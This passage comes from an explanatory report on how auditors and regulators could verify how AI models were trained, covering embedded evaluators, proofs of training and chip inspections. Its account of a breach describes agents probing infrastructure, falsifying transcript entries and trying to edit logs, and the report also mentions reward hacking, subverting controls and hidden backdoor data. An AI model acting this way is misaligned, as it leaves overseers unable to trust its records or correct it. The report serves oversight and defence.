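A developer also uses other models throughout training. One model may decide which web pages to keep, another may write practice problems, and a third may score the attempts during reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the product may write the examples for safety training, as Claude did at Anthropic. Each of these models has its own training history, so a full audit of one model requires the records of several others. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* studies whether hidden traits pass down a line of models, each trained on the previous one's output. If they do, an auditor may have to examine several generations of models. When a developer has copied another company's model through its public interface, the auditor cannot get those earlier records.

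A fault can also begin outside the training data. In reward-hacking experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the programming tasks were ordinary, and the trouble came from scoring that the model could cheat. To find such a flaw, an auditor would have to read the scoring code and look at attempts that earned high marks without doing the task. Training may include thousands of tasks, each with its own scorer.

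The trials a developer abandons also matter. If it tries 50 mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the best safety score, part of that score is probably luck, as with repeated release tests. The auditor therefore needs a list of all the trials and their results, which is easy to keep from the start but difficult to reconstruct a year later.

### Records that are incomplete or wrong

Developers' public accounts of their training data can be very brief. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquired the data for its models o3 and o4-mini. The company's one-sentence account mentioned public information from the internet, material from partners, and contributions from users, trainers and researchers.

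An auditor can ask for more files, but the developer usually decides which ones to provide. OpenAI first gave the Hugging Face investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limitations of this set, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of them duplicates. The investigators significantly expanded and revised their report as a result.

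METR also tested whether the new set was complete by choosing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though most transcripts were missing a small part. An auditor of training could similarly compare a developer's list of training runs with its records of chip use. A run missing from the list would show up as unexplained chip use.

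Models can falsify records as well. Agents in the breach worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents also tried to edit logs afterwards, apparently without success, though METR couldn't rule out that some edits had worked. An honest developer could therefore give an auditor a false record without knowing it. To prevent this, developers could keep logs where the model in training can't reach them.

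### Runs that nobody can afford to repeat

Scientists check a surprising result by repeating the experiment. Repeating the 300-billion-parameter training run would cost about $50 million and take 60 days, so a regulator could hardly do that for every model.

Repeating only part of a run is much cheaper. For some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open family of models, from a checkpoint halfway through. They could do this because Pythia's makers had released the code, the intermediate checkpoints, and the internal state of the training algorithm. A company that keeps only the finished weights can't offer an auditor this option. Researchers are working on mathematical proofs of how a model was trained, which might make repetition unnecessary.

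Even small experiments can become impossible to repeat. Cloud and colleagues did their main work on subliminal learning with GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. Van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat it because OpenAI no longer offers the service. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also notes that OpenAI gave no details of its fine-tuning procedure. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the original results depended on LoRA, although OpenAI presumably could.

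### What deeper access buys

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the value of access in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by asking auditors to find an objective hidden in a model. Auditors who could examine the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model from outside did not. This supports giving auditors access to training data, but the evidence comes from one experiment with one planted objective. The successful auditors also had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

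Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the model's internal activity the probe could use, how many queries or example replies it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
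|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect whether the developer passed off the answer to a different input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal activity |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one internal layer |

The fairness result is encouraging for anyone checking the hiring tool. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a difference in average scores depends only on the outputs.

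In the second task, a developer cheats during the audit by returning the model's answer to an easier question than the one the auditor sent. With only the final answers, the probe did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries it had. Access to the model's first and last layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it, helped the probe find mismatches. Faking consistent activity throughout a network is harder than replacing one answer.

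The lie-detection probe was scored on the chance that it ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 example replies and no internal access, 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and that layer. Access and data could therefore partly replace each other, so an auditor could accept less of one from a reluctant company in exchange for more of the other.

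These figures fell sharply for new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average was 0.99 for the kind of lie the probe was trained on and 0.67 for other kinds. Adding more examples often slightly lowered the average for other kinds, perhaps because the probe learned details peculiar to the first kind. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 could badly overestimate how well the probe would detect a new kind of deception.

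Goyal and colleagues audited finished models, not the training process. Their highest level of access included internal activity but not the weights or training data, and they leave both for future work. Their trade-off may not carry over to questions about training. For example, more queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't have established that Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, but inspecting the training data would have done so quickly.

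### How much confidence an audit can give

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this.

At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly assess a particular system. At the second level, they get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at the risks of the company as a whole. Auditors at the third and fourth levels take progressively less for granted, and only at the fourth could they rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

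Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers whose models are within about a year of the best, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. So no audit available today can rule out serious deception by a determined developer. A regulator can still learn a lot from an audit, because most companies have more to lose from a lie that a former employee might expose than from an embarrassing finding, and many faults in training are probably honest mistakes.

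The proposal suits training better than a test of the finished model would. Depending on the level, auditors might interview staff and examine training processes, how computing power is divided, and the minutes of safety decisions. Interviews can reveal reasons that files may not, such as why a developer abandoned a dataset. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and that the number of auditors will have to grow quickly without a loss of quality.

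By the time auditors publish their findings about a model, the company may have replaced it. Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026. A six-month audit begun in July would have described a model that most customers had stopped using.

They propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Auditors could review what changes slowly, such as company governance, at regular intervals, return after a major release or incident, and leave the fastest changes to automatic monitoring. Findings about training last somewhat longer. An auditor's finding about what went into a particular checkpoint stays true of that checkpoint. Further training makes the finding incomplete but not wrong, so the next auditor can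 build on it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's plan would require embedded evaluators, who can follow a model during training. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies committed to giving outsiders this kind of access. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, describes the commitment in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

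*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) begins its case for placing evaluators inside AI companies with the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders traditionally tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, so they could not have caught behaviour that arose much earlier, in models that OpenAI had no plan to release. Many risks also depend on company procedures that someone has to be inside the company to see, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do after an alert.

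Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) also lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence and that an evaluator would need to verify. The first is that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls. The others are that tests find no tendency to subvert them, that the model never tried to in internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about doing so. An evaluator can check the first claim only with access to the scoring methods and to samples of what they rewarded. Even then, it is hard to prove that none of many thousands of training tasks ever rewarded subversion.

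On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses after post-training for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

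This is much more access than outsiders had before, but less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but sees a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the pilot fulfills separate commitments under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Apollo describes its access as "scoped", and whether six people can answer the question about training will depend on what that scope excludes.

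Companies have real reasons to limit evaluators, since someone who has seen the methods behind the next model might later work for a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. As with redactions under SB 53, readers can't judge whether a deleted passage was really secret.

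Audits can protect a company's secrets without giving the company full control. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full report could go to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, with a shorter version for the public. Under OpenAI's protocols, evaluators must wait before certain moves between employers, a common safeguard in finance. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This wouldn't reveal a suppressed finding, but it would let readers know what the evaluators could not examine.

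Evaluators who work closely with a company may also become too lenient. If they depend on it for workspace, data and future invitations, they have a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody asks them to. They also get to know and like the people whose work they are judging. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on methods to reduce scheming since 2025, so it knows the subject well but also has a reason to keep the relationship on good terms.

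More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on this problem, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They say developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it. They also want companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. With four groups at OpenAI, a gentle report from one would be easier to notice if another wrote a critical report on an overlapping subject. A state could also assign the evaluators itself, so that a company couldn't replace a critical one.

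Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Their results on fairness in hiring favour outside auditors, who can run thousands of queries. For questions about training, there may be no good substitute for embedded evaluators.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI gave outsiders unusual access after the Hugging Face breach, so the investigation is a useful test of what such access can achieve. On 29 July it agreed to an independent investigation by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their report on 26 August. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days on its premises. They could ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions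 the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators accepted computing credits but no payment. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

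Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls the arrangement an excellent precedent. OpenAI was under no obligation to allow the investigation, and it gave the investigators more time and data when they asked. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that their work informed its own analysis, and that it also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. A commenter on Greenblatt's post on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American plane crash, required by law if necessary.

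Both views have some merit. The investigators reconstructed the agents' behaviour in detail and were frank about the gaps, which an investigator controlled by the company would probably not have been. They also reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had that worry.

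The terms also excluded how the behaviour arose during training, which is the most important question here. OpenAI thinks training may have reinforced the agents' habit of probing its infrastructure, but the outsiders could not check this or assess the company's safeguards and planned remedies. Six days were barely enough for the seven agreed questions. Investigating the training would have required the scoring code, earlier checkpoints and transcripts going back to at least May.

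### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had done (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called its investigation thorough in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

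The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

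The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't disclose without revealing the same sensitive information. A company that never enforced confidentiality would also find it harder to let evaluators in, because it couldn't control what information got out. But if Korbak's account is accurate, an employee lost his job over contact with the outside evaluator that OpenAI had invited.

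Either way, the dismissals could make audits harder. The Hugging Face investigators learned from OpenAI's researchers how the company had assembled their datasets. Employees who are unsure which answers could get them dismissed will probably say less, and an auditor may never learn about an abandoned experiment or a missing log. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilot cover discussions with employees. A law could require every developer to tell its staff in writing what they must withhold from an evaluator, and could protect staff who answer any other question.

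## Can technical records prove how a model was trained?

If auditors could check the training record against the model itself, they would rely less on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. Suppose the developer of the 300-billion-parameter model gives a verifier, such as a regulator or an auditor, the finished weights and a training record. The verifier wants to know whether the recorded process would produce these weights, and whether the record leaves out anything important, such as an extra dataset. The developer wants the check to keep its data, weights and methods secret.

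In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define what a check of a training record must achieve. An honest record must pass with high probability, and a record that names the wrong data must fail with high probability, whatever feasible method the developer used to forge it. They assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to get away with it. The check must also use far less computing than the training, or governments would have to spend as much on computing as the whole industry. Because such a limited check will miss very small lies, they concentrate on records that are wrong about a substantial part of the data.

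### Rerunning parts of the training

Training consists of many small updates. In each one, the algorithm processes a batch of data and adjusts the weights slightly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, used this to design a proof that a verifier can check piece by piece:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which data it used in each update, and a hash of that data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code.
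2. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights were random, or that they came from an earlier model with its own proof.
4. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and compares the result with the weights the developer saved. If the two are close enough, that segment passes.

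The developer can withhold its data, revealing only what the verifier needs to rerun selected segments of training. Jia and colleagues propose rerunning the segments where the weights changed most, because a forger's shortcuts tend to cause large jumps in the weights.

Proof of learning was designed mainly for disputes over stolen models and for companies that pay others to do part of their training. Those uses require only that forging a proof takes at least as much work as training the model. A regulator has a harder problem, because the developer did train the model and may be lying only about how. Choi and colleagues report that researchers have since forged proofs of learning.

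The third step also matters for businesses that retrain someone else's model. The software firm with the hiring tool could prove its own retraining, but it would also need a proof from the original developer to make the record complete. Together, these proofs would cover only the history of the model's weights, not any other models that wrote training examples or scored answers.

### How many segments to rerun

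Repeating the whole run would cost another $50 million, so the verifier takes a random sample. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier reruns k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the training segments are false and the verifier reruns k segments at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − f)^k. A 95% chance of detection therefore takes about 300 reruns if 1% of the segments are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

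The cost of rerunning segments depends on their length. If the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints, one for every 2 billion tokens, rerunning 300 segments repeats 3% of the training and costs about $1.5 million. Rerunning 3,000 repeats 30% and costs $15 million. With 100,000 checkpoints, the same numbers of reruns would cost a tenth as much, but storage would cost $1.2 million a month instead of $120,000, assuming 600 gigabytes per checkpoint and $20 per terabyte per month. An accurate rerun also needs the internal state of the training algorithm, which can take up several times as much space as the weights.

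Random sampling is unlikely to catch a lie that affects very little of the run. The 250 malicious documents in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues could all fit into one segment. If the verifier reran 300 of the 10,000 segments, it would have a 3% chance of checking that one.

The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false segment it reruns. If it recognises only half of them, it needs about 600 reruns instead of 300. The developer must also commit to the whole record before learning which segments the verifier will choose.

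### Why an honest rerun doesn't match exactly

Computer chips round the results of their calculations, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently.

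A verifier therefore can't check how a model was trained just by comparing hashes of the final weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between two such hashes proves nothing. It suggests using hashes for the stages that repeat exactly, such as data preparation, and other evidence for the training itself.

Jia and colleagues deal with the problem by accepting any result within a set distance of the saved weights. That distance must be large enough for honest developers to pass but small enough that dishonest ones can't hide changes within it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect some small changes to the weights, which might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

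Developers can also make training repeat exactly. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that this added 1.6% to 8.2% overhead when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Some ways of dividing a larger model among chips are much harder to make repeatable. With existing software, doing so would reduce the speed at which those chips exchange data by 64% to 89%.

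### Checking which data the developer used

Choi and colleagues add two checks that take much less computation than rerunning the training. The first stops a developer from inventing a more respectable dataset afterwards. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into one number, which determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later replaces even one document in the record, the number changes, and the entire data order changes with it and no longer fits the checkpoints.

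The other check uses the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. For each passage, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.0 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.0 to 2.8. Memorisation, the gap between the two losses, has risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the developer trained on the passage between the checkpoints. One passage is weak evidence, so the verifier tests a sample from every segment of training. If a segment fails, or if the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount, the verifier reruns that segment.

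With a sample of 1% of the data, these checks take 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting reruns. They could reveal that a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment, which would help expose a company that falsely claimed to have done safety training. But the main experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion tokens. The 300-billion-parameter example takes about 5.5 million times as much computing as those experiments. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion parameters, though it seemed weaker near the end of training.

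The memorisation check can't find data that the developer left out of the record, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. Large additions caused unusual changes in the weights, and reruns confirmed them. The method can't yet detect a modest addition in a few segments, such as a few pirated books or data that plants a behaviour. The verifier also has to see the data, code and weights, although Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

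The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces that data during training, so nobody can fix its order in advance. This is a serious gap, since the faults that MacDiarmid and colleagues found arose in reinforcement learning. Storing the data is affordable, though. The 80 trillion tokens of attempts in the earlier example would take up 320 terabytes at four bytes per token and cost about $6,400 a month to store. With the attempts, their scores and the scoring code, a verifier could recheck a sample of the rewards, though it might not be able to recreate the websites or software the model had been using.

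### Checking during the run

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check updates during training. After each update, their software records fingerprints of the weights and the data, signs the entry and links it to the previous one, so removing an entry later would break the chain. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates and compares the results. A verifier can then check the chain without learning the training method.

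For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. Nobody has tested it on the 300-billion-parameter run, but the same overhead there would add about 11 days and $9.5 million. That is a lot to ask of every developer, though much less than repeating the run.

The method caught nearly all meaningful additions, omissions and substitutions of data in tests that spread the changes evenly through the run. If a developer slipped hidden documents into 250 updates, checking 1% of all updates would have a 92% chance of catching at least one, but that chance would fall to 1% if the developer could put all the documents into a single update.

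A verifier can also check whether the recorded data included a particular text. This would help with the release tests discussed earlier, where a developer should keep some cases out of training. The check could show that the exact test questions were absent, but it would miss a paraphrase, which has a different hash.

The weak point is that the checking program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. This protection may be good enough for their purpose of helping researchers trust each other's results, but a company with billions of dollars at stake could put much more effort into breaking it.

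### Proofs that keep the training secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to its data and starting weights, which works much like a hash. It then expresses a training update as a huge set of equations connecting all the intermediate values. The proof must include answers to random challenges about these equations, and if the values don't satisfy them, the answers will almost certainly be wrong.

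*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes such proofs for a network with 10 million weights that learned from 16 examples at a time. Proving one update took 22 minutes. The researchers combined the proofs as training went on, so the final proof was 1.36 megabytes and a verifier could check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the training lasted.

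The 300-billion-parameter model has 30,000 times as many weights, so if proving time rose in proportion, a single update on 16 examples would take about 15 months to prove. The full run has 1.25 million updates of 16 million tokens each. Faster machines would not reduce the proving time nearly enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimates that such proofs multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would bring a $50 million run to $25 trillion.

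Proofs for small retraining jobs are much closer to practical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews proof systems for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one update takes two to four minutes on one chip, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. A job of 1,000 updates would take up to three days to prove. The software firm could manage that, and could show a regulator that it had used only the applications it declared without handing over anyone's CV.

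Producing these proofs is slow partly because AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic with much longer numbers. The proofs also have to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA update of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which the software has to process layer by layer.

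*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by having the developer prove how well a particular checkpoint predicts text chosen by an auditor. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation that the paper covered took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long the training had been. Such a proof could stop a developer from secretly substituting another model during a test, but it doesn't show what data or steps produced the checkpoint.

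Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs are possible even for the largest models. In their design, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and procedure before the run, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during it. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between machines as independent evidence. The verifier then picks random pieces of the calculation, and the developer has to prove only those pieces. The researchers propose checking 4,605 random entries in a table of results. By the formula above, this leaves about one chance in 10^20 of missing an error that affects 1% of the entries.

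They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working version could be ready in about three years, but nobody has built it yet. They list 13 unsolved problems, and they would have to redesign the method if they found a fundamental obstacle to proving the backward pass. The first version would leave out reinforcement learning and models that use only part of their weights for each token, so it wouldn't cover many of today's leading models.

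### Runs that nobody declared

All these methods begin with a record the developer chooses to provide. If a company trains a second model in secret, there is no record to check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes inspecting the chips for evidence of such training.

In this scheme, software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory and stores a hash of them that the owner can't change. Inspectors visit a random selection of chips and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a training record that would lead to those weights, and the verifier tests that record with methods like the ones above. Governments also track who owns each chip, so that a company can't hide a few thousand of them in another building.

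A large run needs many chips, so it is hard to hide from random inspections. If a secret run used 5% of a company's chips and left a hash on each, inspecting 59 chips would give a 95% chance of finding one that was used. Shavit's estimates also account for chips that saved nothing during the run. With a threshold of about 10^25 operations and a company with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the threshold within 30 days of its end. Covering 10 million chips of a more powerful type worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

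Those numbers need recalculating as chips become faster and more numerous. The scheme also misses runs on older chips without the necessary security features, small runs such as distillation, and copies of a finished model. Many AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish it from training, so some chips would have to be exempt.

Most methods for proving how a model was trained still need development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies cryptographic proofs of training as "requires R&D". It also describes a more ambitious design, in which a separate processor in a tamper-proof case counts operations and records hashes of the training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think special verification chips would take six to ten years to design, make and install.

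Other researchers want to add monitoring to existing data centres. Cankaya's draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes placing simple devices on the cables that connect AI servers to the outside. The devices would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and isolated computers on the developer's premises would repeat the corresponding work and report whether it broke the rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording step.

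Cankaya had rival governments in mind and doubts they could learn enough from totals such as a model's training compute. A domestic regulator could manage with less information, because it can question a company's staff and punish false statements. Even the rough comparison of chip use with declared training runs mentioned earlier would be useful to it. That comparison has to include reinforcement learning, in which the model's generation of attempts at tasks may look like ordinary service to customers.

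*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to show that a data centre is not training a frontier model. It argues that work for customers divides naturally into separate compartments, while frontier training does not. A company could then prove that its machines were working separately without revealing what they were doing.

Experts give very different accounts of what can be verified today. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, finds that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that there is currently no technical way to check developers' claims about their training. The two views are easier to reconcile if they concern different claims, since checking that a data centre is idle is much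 simpler than checking which books a model learned from.

### A true record of an unsafe model

Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer did what the record describes. It could confirm which reward the developer used, but not that the reward was well designed. A completely accurate record can also contain no sign of a trait that the model picked up through subliminal learning.

A proof could have established that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test. An examiner would still have had to test the model in other situations and decide how much misbehaviour was acceptable.

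A verified record can become more useful with time. If a developer had committed to its training data before Betley and colleagues published their results on insecure code, an inspector could afterwards search that data for similar examples, knowing that the developer had not changed it in the meantime.

### Which legal claims could a verifier check today?

Verifiers can already check some claims about training at any scale, but no existing method can check others. Several of the checks require access that auditors rarely get.

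| Claim | Can a verifier check it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| The developer has not changed its record since a certain date | Yes, if it published hashes on that date |
| A certain document is in the declared data | Yes, with the data or suitable hashes |
| The declared data meets a limit on harmful content | Yes, by sampling or searching it |
| A certain part of the run happened as recorded | Largely, with the checkpoints, data, code and similar chips |
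| The run stayed below 10^25 operations | Partly, by comparing the record with chip use |
| The developer used no other data | Not for a frontier model |
| The company has no other large runs | Not reliably, without tracking its chips |
| The model is safe | No |

Tools for the simplest checks exist. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that runs a training job, then signs a list of the data, settings and results that includes their hashes. The prototype handles only small models for images and tables, but hashing and signing files works the same way for large models.

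An EU official could check whether the data behind a developer's public summary matches the data in its technical documentation, but not whether both leave out the same pirated library. Chinese regulators can easily check whether the dataset a company presents meets the 5% limit on harmful content, but it is much harder for them to check the dataset it actually used. Compliance with a compute threshold can be checked in part. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations when it used 3.6 × 10^25 has to explain what its chips were doing for three-quarters of the time, but one that reports slightly less than it used could probably hide the difference.

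A developer could in principle rerun parts of a frontier training run on its own cluster under supervision, but the verifier would need checkpoints that developers don't have to keep. The developer would also have to publish its hashes during training, because hashes first created when an investigator arrives two years later show only what the files looked like on that day.

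## Who should enforce the rules, and with what powers?

Most methods of checking a training record need evidence that only the developer can provide, such as checkpoints, chip logs and hashes published during the run. A developer with something to hide won't provide it voluntarily, and one that discovers a danger may decide to carry on anyway. Someone else therefore needs the power to demand evidence and, in bad cases, to stop the developer.

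### Seven powers and what mistakes cost

At any stage, a regulator might demand information from a company or enter it and test its models. It might also order changes to a model or its safeguards, halt a training run, block a release, or recall a model already on the market. Fines are a punishment imposed after a company breaks a rule.

| Power | Evidence it needs | Cost of using it wrongly | Cost of failing to use it |
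|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Only that the law covers the company | Staff time and a risk of leaks | The regulator hears of dangers from the press |
| Enter and test | Doubtful or incomplete answers, or a random schedule | Exposed secrets and some delay | False records go unchallenged |
| Order changes | A specific fault | A worse model, if the remedy backfires | A known fault reaches users |
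| Halt a training run | Signs of danger now, such as an escape from a sandbox | Idle chips and late research | Theft or an attack before release |
| Block a release | Results that fall short of a standard set in advance | Lost sales, and users go without | Harm, which is permanent if the weights are public |
| Recall a model | Actual harm, or a serious risk of it | Businesses that depend on the model stop work | The harm continues |
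| Fine | Proof of a past breach | An honest company pays | Companies treat the rules as optional |

Justifying a halt to a training run takes much less evidence than justifying the recall of a finished model. Suppose a model might do $1 billion of damage, the amount that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. Stopping the $50 million run from earlier sections for two weeks would idle about $11.7 million of computing. If the halt would prevent the damage, it is worth ordering once the chance of that damage exceeds about 1.2%. Now suppose the model is on sale and 20,000 businesses would each lose $2,000 a day without it. A two-week recall would cost $560 million, so the chance of damage would have to exceed 56% to justify it.

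These calculations leave out deaths and the value of delayed research, and they assume that someone can estimate the chance of harm, but the difference between the two cases is still large enough to matter. The difference is also convenient, because evidence about a half-trained model is usually weak. A developer can restart a halted run from its last checkpoint, but nobody can take back published weights.

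When a regulator orders changes, it would do better to specify the result it wants and let the developer choose the method, because choosing the right method is harder than it looks. In the reward-hacking experiments, the remedy that worked was to permit the cheating, which an official might easily have forbidden.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

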